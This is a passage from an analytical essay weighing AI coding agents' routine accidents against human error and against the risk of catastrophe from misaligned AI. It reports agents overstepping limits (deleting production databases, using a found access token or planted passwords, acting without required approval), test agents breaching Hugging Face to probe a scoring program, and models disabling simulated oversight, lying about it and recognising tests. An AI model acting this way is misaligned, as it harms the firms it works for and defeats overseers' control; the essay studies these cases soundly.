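Faros, another company that sells software for managing engineering work, reports a far larger effect in data on 22,000 developers. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. *AI Engineering the Acceleration Whiplash* presents these findings and states in one heading that the probability of an incident per change has more than tripled. It corrects this in the text below, explaining that the figure is a ratio, that one change can be linked to several incidents, and that some incidents don't come from changes.

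The 242% is also hard to reconcile with other numbers. 7ynk3r, who attributes it to DORA, adds that monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%. For both figures to hold across the same teams, the number of pull requests would have had to fall by more than half, yet Faros reports that output rose. Faros may have averaged the ratio over teams, so that a few teams with very few pull requests raised the average. The DORA figure matches Faros's so closely that it is probably the same measurement and shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence.

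Some firms report no deterioration. Tunguz lists several in *AI engineering productivity anything but normal*, including Nvidia and Replit. Nvidia reports three times as much committed code with flat bug rates. Replit reports that it doubled its team and tripled output per engineer while incidents stayed flat. These are the firms' own claims, and both firms profit when others use AI. It is also unclear whether Replit's "flat" refers to incidents per month or incidents per change. Its total output rose sixfold on these figures, so the first reading means each change became five-sixths less likely to cause an incident, while the second means Replit has six times as many incidents as before.

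### Reverts at one company

The study by He and colleagues is the most useful here because no vendor wrote it and the records are unusually complete. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a customer-support software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study period, developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, had fallen slightly.

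If reverts' share had stayed the same, they would have doubled along with everything else, but they rose less. He and colleagues estimated how each developer's own output changed with AI use. At April 2026 levels of use, reverts were up by a factor of 1.4, all pull requests by 1.8, and bug fixes by 2.6. Converting these estimates to other units of exposure gives quite different results from the same records.

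| Unit of exposure | Change in reverts | Change in bug-fix pull requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per developer | +43% | +161% |
| Per pull request | −20% | +46% |
| Per line of code changed | −36% | +16% |

A manager could truthfully report that reverts had either fallen by a third or risen by nearly half. The estimates are also uncertain. When He et al. compared each developer only with coworkers in the same month, the increase in reverts when developers first used AI was too small to distinguish from zero.

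Reverts also fell per change while fixes rose. AI may have made repairs easier, so that developers now have an agent fix a faulty change they would once have undone. Reverts would then fall even if faults did not. Alternatively, developers may have had time to clear a backlog of old bugs, which would reduce accidents. He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell old defects from new ones.

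They did check whether AI-made changes needed more repairs afterwards. Within seven days of merging one, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. After adjustment, the difference between the two increases was 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Developers who merge AI-made changes seem to be busier in general, not especially busy with repairs.

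In the study, AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts after June 2025. This means they were less likely to undo earlier changes. The figure does not show whether AI-written code was itself reverted less often.

Meanwhile, the company's code review changed. Pull requests grew 3.1 times and reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. If AI reviewers miss faults that people would have caught, more faults get through review, and some may not surface for months. He et al. therefore claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality. They also note that measuring reverts and follow-up fixes does not capture production incidents.

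The firm is also not typical. It had many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools, and the gain in output was small and statistically uncertain in code repositories created before 2022. Other research is divided. He and colleagues cite one study in which agents' code needed more rewriting than people's, and a controlled experiment in which later developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI than code written without it. CircleCI, which sells tools for testing and deploying code, reports in *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) that AI-driven changes broke more often and took longer to fix, though a small minority of teams increased their volume and stayed stable.

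### More code than releases

Much of the extra code that developers produce with AI tools doesn't reach customers, so it can't harm them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With the full set of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the packaged versions that users install, rose by only 30%.

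The expansion effect depends on which of these steps produces the accidents. A developer causes 180% more accidents if each commit carries the same risk as before, but only 30% more if the risk comes with each release. The first figure is too high if some of the committed code never ships, and the second is too low if each release now contains far more new code, so the true increase is probably somewhere between them.

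Lines of code are an even worse unit. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines written by 741% and releases by 20%. Suppose one release in 20 fails, both before and after a firm adopts these agents. Total failures then rise by 20%, but failures per line fall by 86%, so a firm that tracked defects per thousand lines would see a large improvement.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps became more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Apps that are rarely used can do little harm or good, so this part of the expansion probably has a small accident cost and little value. The study measured software quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and its data don't cover the internal systems of banks, hospitals and other firms, where a failure may cost a great deal.

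### Three deleted databases

Individual accidents help explain the size of the loss. Kaya and colleagues describe two recent cases in which a coding agent deleted a production database. The table compares them with GitLab's 2017 accident, in which a person did the same.

| | DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | PocketOS, April 2026 | GitLab, January 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who acted | Coding agent | Coding agent | Engineer |
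| Action | Ran a command that removes cloud infrastructure, using an out-of-date list of what existed | Used an access token from an unrelated file to delete the storage volume | Ran a deletion on the wrong server |
| Missing safeguard | Backups that the same command couldn't delete | A token with narrower powers, and backups kept off the volume | Working backups, and warnings that reached staff |
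| Recovery | A copy that Amazon's support staff held internally, a day later | The hosting provider's own backups | A snapshot that an engineer had made for an unrelated test |
| Known loss | A day without the data | No permanent loss of the database | 18 hours offline, and permanent loss of data on at least 5,000 projects |

The two agents did more thorough damage, because they destroyed the backups along with the database, but the engineer's mistake caused more permanent data loss. In all three cases, recovery depended on a copy that survived by chance. If Amazon's staff had kept no copy, DataTalks.Club's accident could have become the worst of the three without the agent doing anything differently.

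The net count depends on what a person would have done with the same job. An engineer migrating DataTalks.Club's servers could have used the same out-of-date list. But Terraform, the program the agent was running, shows by default what it is about to remove and asks for confirmation. An engineer would therefore have had a chance to notice that the database was included, though tired engineers do approve such removals without reading them.

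The PocketOS case is further from ordinary human error. The agent was working on a test system when its credentials failed to match, and it looked for others. Some employees would also use a password they found, but most would probably ask first, and fewer would then delete a volume with it, as the agent did. In the database trials by Kaya and colleagues, agents with restricted access sometimes used a planted password, so the behaviour isn't unique to PocketOS.

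PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, afterwards changed its system to delay deletions. The delay protects customers from mistakes by engineers as well as agents, so it lowers the average loss for both. A firm that compares its agents in late 2026 with its staff in 2024 would wrongly credit the agents with the benefit of such changes.

### When the firm blames the user

Press reports in 2026 linked outages at Amazon's cloud business to an AI coding tool, but Amazon blamed user error. Both descriptions fit the outage in mainland China, where the coding agent Kiro took the service down without the required approval, using permissions a person had given it.

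Amazon's description may be the more useful one for preventing another outage, since a manager can reduce permissions in an afternoon. But it is a poor rule for deciding whether an accident counts against agents or humans. Agents always run with permissions that somebody granted, so the rule would never count an accident against an agent, however many databases it deleted. By the same reasoning, PocketOS's accident was the fault of whoever left a powerful token in a file, and the Replit deletion was the fault of whoever put live and test data together.

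The invented firm from earlier sections shows how much the rule can change the result. Its agent has 10 accidents a year at $2,000 each, and its staff would have had 20 at $1,500 each. Suppose overly broad permissions contributed to six of the agent's accidents and would have contributed to 12 of the staff's.

| Treatment of accidents that involve broad permissions | Agent | People | Net accident cost |
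| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count each under whoever was doing the job | $20,000 | $30,000 | −$10,000 |
| Drop the agent's six as user error | $8,000 | $30,000 | −$22,000 |
| Move the agent's six to the human column | $8,000 | $42,000 | −$34,000 |
| Drop them from both columns | $8,000 | $12,000 | −$4,000 |

Only the first row describes the firm's actual position. Moving agents' accidents to the human column is the worst error because each accident then counts twice, lowering the cost of using agents and raising the cost of employing people. This can happen unintentionally. An outage survey with a question about human error would record Amazon's outage as a human failure, and an analyst who used that survey as a human baseline would count the outage in the agents' favor.

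If a firm follows the opposite rule and counts every accident in which AI wrote some of the code, it will soon attribute nearly all accidents to agents. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label by April 2026. A developer may have planned one of those changes in detail and used an agent only to type it. A firm can count accidents by who was doing the job only if it records this separately from which tools they used and whose mistake made the accident possible.

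### Per change and in total

The evidence doesn't establish whether AI raises or lowers the number of accidents per change. Cortex, Faros and CircleCI all report more failures, but they sell products to firms worried about failures, and none shows what would have happened without AI. The independent study found fewer reverts per change, but also more bug fixes and less human review. CodeRabbit's result suggests that changes made with AI start with more errors, some of which may occur because the changes are larger. A small rise in accidents seems slightly more likely than a fall, though one good study of production incidents could reverse that judgement.

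Total accidents have probably increased where developers use agents heavily. As with the customer requests, the total rises once the volume of work grows by more than a factor of *h*/*a*, the human accident cost per task divided by the agent's. If we use reverts as a proxy for accidents and assume they all cost the same, the 20% fall in reverts per pull request that He and colleagues found gives a threshold of 1.25, and pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 1.8. In Cortex's data the rate per change also rose, so any growth in volume adds to the total. The main reason for doubt is that some of the extra changes are bug fixes. If most of these removed old defects, they may have prevented later accidents.

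These are all counts, and the accident cost could move the other way. The most important missing figure is the average loss from a failed change, measured separately for agents and people doing comparable work. Estimates of how often changes fail mostly differ by tens of percent, whereas the loss from a single failure may range from ten minutes of work to a company's customer records.

Rare large losses could outweigh a lower failure rate here too, and they are hard to observe. Suppose 5% of people's changes fail and only 4% of agents' do, but one in 10,000 of people's failures destroys a company's main data, compared with two in 10,000 of agents'. If each group made 196,212 changes, the number in He and colleagues' dataset, we would expect about one such disaster from people and between one and two from agents. No single company could detect that difference, so firms would have to pool their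 records of what broke, which change caused it, whether a person or an agent made the change, and how much the damage cost to fix.

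## Set the result beside the risk from misaligned AI

Waymo can count its crashes, but nobody can count catastrophes from misaligned AI, because none has happened. An analyst can still work out how likely one would have to be to outweigh routine accidents. This is the break-even probability, the yearly chance of a catastrophe at which its expected cost equals the yearly cost of routine accidents:

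$$\text{break-even probability} = \frac{\text{yearly accident cost}}{\text{loss in a catastrophe}} .$$

As an invented example, suppose AI agents worldwide cause $50 billion of accidents a year, and people doing the same work would have caused $45 billion. Suppose also that a catastrophe from misaligned AI would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output.

| Count | Yearly accident cost | Break-even probability |
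| --- | --- | --- |
| Gross | $50 billion | 0.05% a year, or one in 2,000 |
| Net | $5 billion | 0.005% a year, or one in 20,000 |

Whether we use the gross or net cost of accidents, misalignment is the larger harm if the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, and accidents are the larger harm if it is 0.001%. The choice between gross and net affects the comparison only for chances between these two. At 0.02%, for example, the expected cost of a catastrophe is $20 billion a year, which is less than half the gross accident cost but four times the net cost.

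If the agents improve until their accidents cost no more than the human accidents they replace, the net cost is zero or negative. Any positive probability of catastrophe then makes misalignment the larger expected harm.

That doesn't show that the probability of a catastrophe is high. The break-even probability is calculated from the accident costs and the size of the loss, and neither is evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. If firms everywhere improved their backups, the break-even probability would fall, but AI systems would be no more likely to escape human control. Misalignment can also be the larger harm and still have a small expected cost. If the net accident cost were zero, a one in a billion chance of catastrophe per year would make misalignment the larger harm, at an expected cost of $100,000 a year worldwide.

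When the net cost is negative, it is more useful to calculate the annual chance of catastrophe that would cancel the saving. If agents reduce accident costs by $10 billion a year, that chance is 0.01%. If the chance is lower, agents still reduce the total expected harm from accidents and misaligned AI.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. The break-even calculation applies the same reasoning. The weakness of this reasoning is that an analyst who assumes a large enough loss can make the misalignment risk outweigh the accident result at any probability that nobody can rule out. The analyst therefore needs an independent reason to think that the probability isn't negligible.

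### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Individual answers ran from 0% to 100%, as Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes. (Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. Models learn from what people have written, so their 10% isn't independent evidence.)

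AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business news article, reports that the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Only a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and those at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less at the conferences it drew on. Estimates depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard University, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%. The AI Impacts question also sets no end date and covers every way AI could cause the outcome, including deliberate misuse by people. When the researchers rated specific scenarios for the next thirty years, 46% were substantially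 or extremely concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals, compared with 83% for the spread of false information.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives forecasts for specific dates and defines a catastrophe more narrowly, as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Its panel answered in May and June 2026. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, the chances for the same dates are 1%, 5% and 10%.

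Other surveys use a far lower threshold for catastrophe. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a panel of 272 experts that MIT researchers assembled judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The panel counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, which is a thousandth of the loss in the invented example, so its 10% isn't comparable with the example's break-even figures.

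The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, experts disagree greatly about how likely this is. Some think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour, while others find even human extinction plausible. The report, published in February 2026, judged that systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but fell short of the level that loss of control would require.

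Part of the disagreement may come from what experts have read. Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises Field's two camps: one sees AI as a controllable tool, the other as an uncontrollable agent. The difference in exposure doesn't settle which camp is right, because people who study a danger may understand it better, but people who already fear it are also more likely to study it.

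These surveys all closed before OpenAI's agents attacked another company in summer 2026. Some individual estimates since then are much higher. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that the head of a safety research team at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calling a similar figure not unreasonable. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Journalists seek out striking statements, so these reports are weak evidence of what the typical researcher now thinks.

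### Converting an estimate to a yearly figure

If *P* is the chance of a catastrophe over *T* years and the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance is

$$q = 1 - (1 - P)^{1/T} .$$

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2% estimate for slow progress, spread over the about 74.5 years from mid-2026 to the end of 2100, comes to 0.027% a year. At a loss of $100 trillion, the expected cost is $27 billion a year, which is more than the net accident cost in the invented example but less than the gross cost. The table adds three other estimates. The lowest, also spread over 74.5 years, is an illustrative scenario that *The Economics of p(doom)* associates with the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

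| Estimate | Yearly chance | Larger harm on the gross count | Larger harm on the net count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic team leader: above 10% within a decade | Above 1% | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress: 10% by 2100 | 0.14% | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress: 2% by 2100 | 0.027% | Accidents | Misalignment |
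| LeCun scenario: under 0.01% in total | Under 0.0002% | Accidents | Accidents |

The third row assumes, among other things, that the risk is the same every year, which it won't be. The panel's forecasts for slow progress imply a risk of about 0.018% a year to 2030, 0.046% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.020% after that. All three are between the two break-even figures, so this assumption doesn't affect the comparison.

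The row also counts every AI-related catastrophe as misalignment, although the forecast includes wars, attacks and accidents. On the net count, misalignment remains the larger harm if it makes up at least 18% of the forecast. The panel's published results don't include that share.

The assumed loss is probably too low. If a tenth of the world's population died, $100 trillion would come to about $120,000 per death, with nothing left to cover other damage. A higher loss would strengthen the case that misalignment is the larger harm. The example also holds accident costs at their present level until 2100, which is unrealistic. The AI Impacts median is even harder to convert to an annual risk because it has no end date. A 10% risk comes to 0.35% a year over 30 years but 0.035% a year over 300.

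Accidents can be very large too. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. Cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure were among the most commonly expected causes. A $100 billion error in a power grid would count as an accident, and it would equal two years of gross accident costs in the example.

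### Whether deliberate harm has a human baseline too

An analyst who subtracts human accidents from agents' accidents should also ask whether to subtract human wrongdoing from agents' deliberate harm. People steal from their employers, falsify records and sabotage systems. Giving a bookkeeper's work to an agent, for example, removes the bookkeeper's opportunity to embezzle.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects the most extensive figures. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. The median loss was $104,000 and the mean was $1,457,000. Investigators estimated that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year. ACFE calculates that 5% of world output would be more than $5.5 trillion.

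These figures are too weak to use as a baseline without further work. ACFE asked each investigator to describe only the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and 29% of participants had investigated more than 20 cases in two years. The typical fraud is therefore probably much smaller than $104,000. The 5% is a professional opinion, and the collection doesn't count employees or tasks, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. The collection also covers only fraud for personal gain, so it leaves out an angry employee who wipes a server.

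Even so, if the $5.5 trillion figure were right and agents removed just 1% of it, they would prevent $55 billion of fraud a year, more than all the human accidents cost in the invented example. Agents would probably remove a smaller share of fraud than their share of the work, because they don't replace the costliest fraudsters first. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for other employees. An executive can still steal from a company whose bookkeeping is automated, and may find it easier. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees, so a company with fewer employees has fewer people who might report fraud.

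Symmetrical netting is right for harm on this scale. If an agent bypasses a restriction and costs its firm $50,000, the comparison is with the losses that dishonest or rule-breaking staff would have caused on the same work. The agent's motive may differ from theirs, since it has no use for the money, but that doesn't change the firm's loss.

Loss of control is different because the human baseline is close to zero. Net cost subtracts the harm that people would have caused if they had done the work, and bookkeepers could not end human control of the world, even if many of them were dishonest. People can cause catastrophes in other ways, such as starting a nuclear war or releasing an engineered virus. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI contributing about three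 of the five percentage points. Having an agent process invoices instead of a clerk doesn't remove the other two points, so AI's three points add to them.

There are exceptions. If an AI system took over a job in which a person could start a nuclear war by mistake, that person's error rate would be a proper baseline. AI could also reduce other dangers, for instance by helping to detect a pandemic early, and a full account of its effects should include that benefit. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel doesn't seem to expect a large reduction. With rapid AI progress, the median expert gave 15% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 10% for one related to AI, which leaves about 5% for other causes. With slow progress, the 2% for an AI-related catastrophe was roughly 30% of the total, which suggests a total of nearly 7% and again leaves about 5%. This is a rough calculation from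 medians, and some panellists argued that by then AI would be involved in almost any catastrophe.

Dictatorship may be the nearest human equivalent to loss of control over AI. But dictators die, they need soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and most dictatorships have ended. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control covers outcomes that people can't reverse, or can reverse only at extreme cost. Subtracting the risk of dictatorship from the risk of loss of control would treat a loss that usually ends as if it were permanent.

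### Where an accident ends and misalignment begins

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Insider.gr reports that the researchers running the test didn't know about it, and that hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

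For OpenAI this was an accident, since its testing procedures had gaps and it didn't intend an attack on another company. But the agents' conduct fits misalignment better. The break-in was a step towards a goal that OpenAI hadn't set, whereas the data loss in the Replit case served no apparent goal. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, so the agents may have followed their instructions and picked the wrong target, but that would explain a single stray attack more easily than hundreds of agents working together on an attack.

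The breach matters more as evidence about probability than as a cost. Whatever Hugging Face lost was almost certainly tiny compared with $50 billion, so how the breach is labelled hardly changes either total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for loss of control: sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that allows it. Much of its evidence on deception and evading oversight came from laboratory experiments, while the July attack reached a real company. The attack doesn't provide a rate, because nobody has published how many comparable tests ended without an attack.

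Other cases fit more than one label. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, imagines Bob, who can save his business by using an AI system for strategy. He buys one even though he suspects that such systems will control everything within a few hundred years. Eventually they devote all resources to keeping twenty-first-century businesses thriving. This is misalignment because the systems' strange values prevailed, misuse because Bob knowingly chose it, and perhaps also an accident on the part of legislators who left the choice to people like Bob. Grace concludes that such an outcome results from several parties' choices together and needn't reflect any one party's values.

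In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objects that "accident" makes a catastrophe sound unforeseeable. He expects developers to deploy dangerous systems recklessly because competition rewards recklessness, much as it rewards pollution. In his view, calling the result an accident excuses people who should have known better, while calling it misuse wrongly suggests that somebody intended the harm.

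Several researchers disagreed with Krueger about the word "accident". Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes gave the example of someone who drives with his eyes closed on a dare and "accidentally" hits a shop. They are right about ordinary usage, and a routine accident can also be negligent. But Krueger's point about incentives holds whichever word is used, because a developer that doesn't pay for accidents will allow too many of them.

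In that exchange, Byrnes uses "accident" for every bad outcome that the designers didn't want, including one in which an AI system kills everybody. Accident figures from a source that uses the word this way include misalignment, so they could mislead anyone who borrows them.

Classifying accidents differently can shrink or reverse the result. Suppose agents knowingly bypassed a restriction in $10 billion of their $50 billion in accidents, and human workers did the same in $6 billion of their $45 billion. If an analyst counted these cases as deliberate harm instead, the agents' net accident cost would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion.

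| Treatment | Net accident cost | Net deliberate harm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave everything under accidents | $50bn − $45bn = +$5bn | 0 | +$5bn |
| Move only the agents' cases | $40bn − $45bn = −$5bn | +$10bn | +$5bn |
| Move both groups' cases | $40bn − $39bn = +$1bn | $10bn − $6bn = +$4bn | +$5bn |

The total is the same in every row. But moving only the agents' cases makes the agents' accident record look better than the human workers' and pushes the break-even probability below zero. The last row applies the same rule to agents and human workers.

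### An illustrative split between accidents and defection

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Decomposition*, part of an online guide to estimating the harm from handing work to AI, calculates the expected harm from accidents and from defection for an imaginary research assistant. Defection is its term for deliberate harm, where the system in effect pursues something other than the interests of whoever it works for. In its illustrative figures, accidents account for $1,276 of expected harm and defection for $494, or 28% of the total.

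These are gross figures. If people doing the same work would have caused *x* dollars of accidental harm and *y* of deliberate harm, defection becomes the larger net cost when 494 − *y* is more than 1,276 − *x*, or

$$x - y > 782 .$$

| Human accidents | Human deliberate harm | Net accidents | Net defection | Larger net cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not subtracted | Not subtracted | $1,276 | $494 | Accidents |
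| $1,000 | Not subtracted | $276 | $494 | Defection |
| $1,000 | $150 | $276 | $344 | Defection |
| $1,000 | $400 | $276 | $94 | Accidents |
| $1,400 | $150 | −$124 | $344 | Defection |

The human figures are also invented. If staff cause many accidents and little deliberate harm, subtracting the human harm from the AI's makes defection a larger net risk than accidents, but this may not hold if staff also steal a good deal. An analyst who subtracts only the human accidents would therefore sometimes reach the wrong answer, as the fourth row shows.

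Most of the $494 comes from a guess about the coordinator, the component that assigns tasks and permissions to the assistant's other components. The framework assumes a 0.4% chance that the coordinator deliberately grants excessive permissions, at a cost of $100,000, which contributes $400. If that chance were 0.1%, the figure the framework uses for granting them by mistake, the total expected cost of defection would be $194.

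The example also leaves out losses above $1 million. Including a $100 trillion catastrophe with a one in 100 billion chance would add $1,000 to the expected cost of defection, tripling it. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so it is better to put ordinary defection and catastrophe in separate rows, each with its own human baseline.

### Whether better agents shift the balance

The Delegation Risk Framework claims that as AI systems become more capable, accidents fall and defection may rise. If so, misalignment would cause a growing share of the harm even if the total shrank.

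For a fixed set of tasks, the first half has fairly good support, including the steep fall in side effects on WorkBench, but it is less secure for total accident costs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that agents fail more often on longer tasks and can do more harm than systems that only produce text. If firms give better agents longer jobs and wider permissions, the accident cost per job can rise even though the agents make fewer errors on the same job. Incompetence can also protect a firm, as in the tests by Shayegani and colleagues, where small models often set out to do something harmful but failed to complete it.

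Evidence for the second half is mostly about what models can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models got better during 2025 at planning and undermining oversight, and they now regularly recognise when they are being tested. In one experiment, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. An instruction like that makes bad behaviour more likely, so the experiment doesn't show how often models behave this way at work. Better models might also follow their developers' intentions more closely. Insider.gr quotes an analyst who notes that OpenAI describes its latest model as safer than earlier ones, though it may be less transparent.

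The "may" in the framework's claim is therefore about right. The Hugging Face breach makes a rise in defection more plausible, but there is no series of defection rates over time like the one for side effects. Such a series would be hard to build. A model that recognises a test can behave better in it than it would elsewhere, so a low measured rate could mean either less defection or better concealment.

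### What a negative net cost means for policy

A negative net cost means that delaying the use of agents has a cost. If agents would reduce accident costs by $10 billion a year, a one-year delay would result in $10 billion of avoidable accident costs from human error. This resembles the case for releasing driverless cars early.

Delay may still be worth the cost. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, lowering its chance by 0.01 percentage points in total would justify a delay that costs $10 billion. That reduction is a thousandth of the 10% that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave for rapid progress. The calculation leaves out AI's other benefits, which would make delay more expensive. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes them by considering how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. The calculation also assumes that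 delay makes AI safer, which might be true if researchers use the time to improve oversight, but might not be if careful developers stop while careless ones continue.

Because the net accident cost is negative, routine accidents are a poor reason to restrict AI agents. If a government banned office agents because they delete files, more files would be lost, since human workers doing the same tasks delete more of them. Misalignment could still be a strong reason for restraint, and it is a better argument for slowing AI down than a list of agents' mistakes.

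The accident savings and the catastrophic risk may come from different systems, so these two readings conflict less than they seem to. An agent that enters invoices can prevent many errors without being able to escape human control. A government could encourage firms to use such agents while restricting the training of more powerful ones. The distinction will be less clear if the same general model does both routine and more demanding work, as it increasingly does in software.

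Taking the risk seriously doesn't commit anyone to a particular pace of AI development. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts asked the researchers which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. They agreed more on safety research, which 72% wanted to increase.

The accidents that agents cause still matter when the net cost is negative, partly as warnings. When an agent finds an administrator's password and uses it to bypass a block, its developer learns something useful, even if another agent avoids a typing error that a clerk would have made. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists gave lower odds of catastrophe because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Smaller disasters can do that only if someone records them individually instead of just reporting a net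 total.

The Delegation Risk Framework points out that accidents leave traces in logs. A system pursuing its own aims, however, may hide what it does. A run of serious accidents is a good reason to look for misalignment, but a year with few accidents isn't good evidence against it, especially if the agents have become better at recognising tests.

Accidents caused by agents also affect particular people, even when the total number of accidents falls. A hospital whose agents lose fewer test results than its staff did still has to find the affected patients and repeat their tests.
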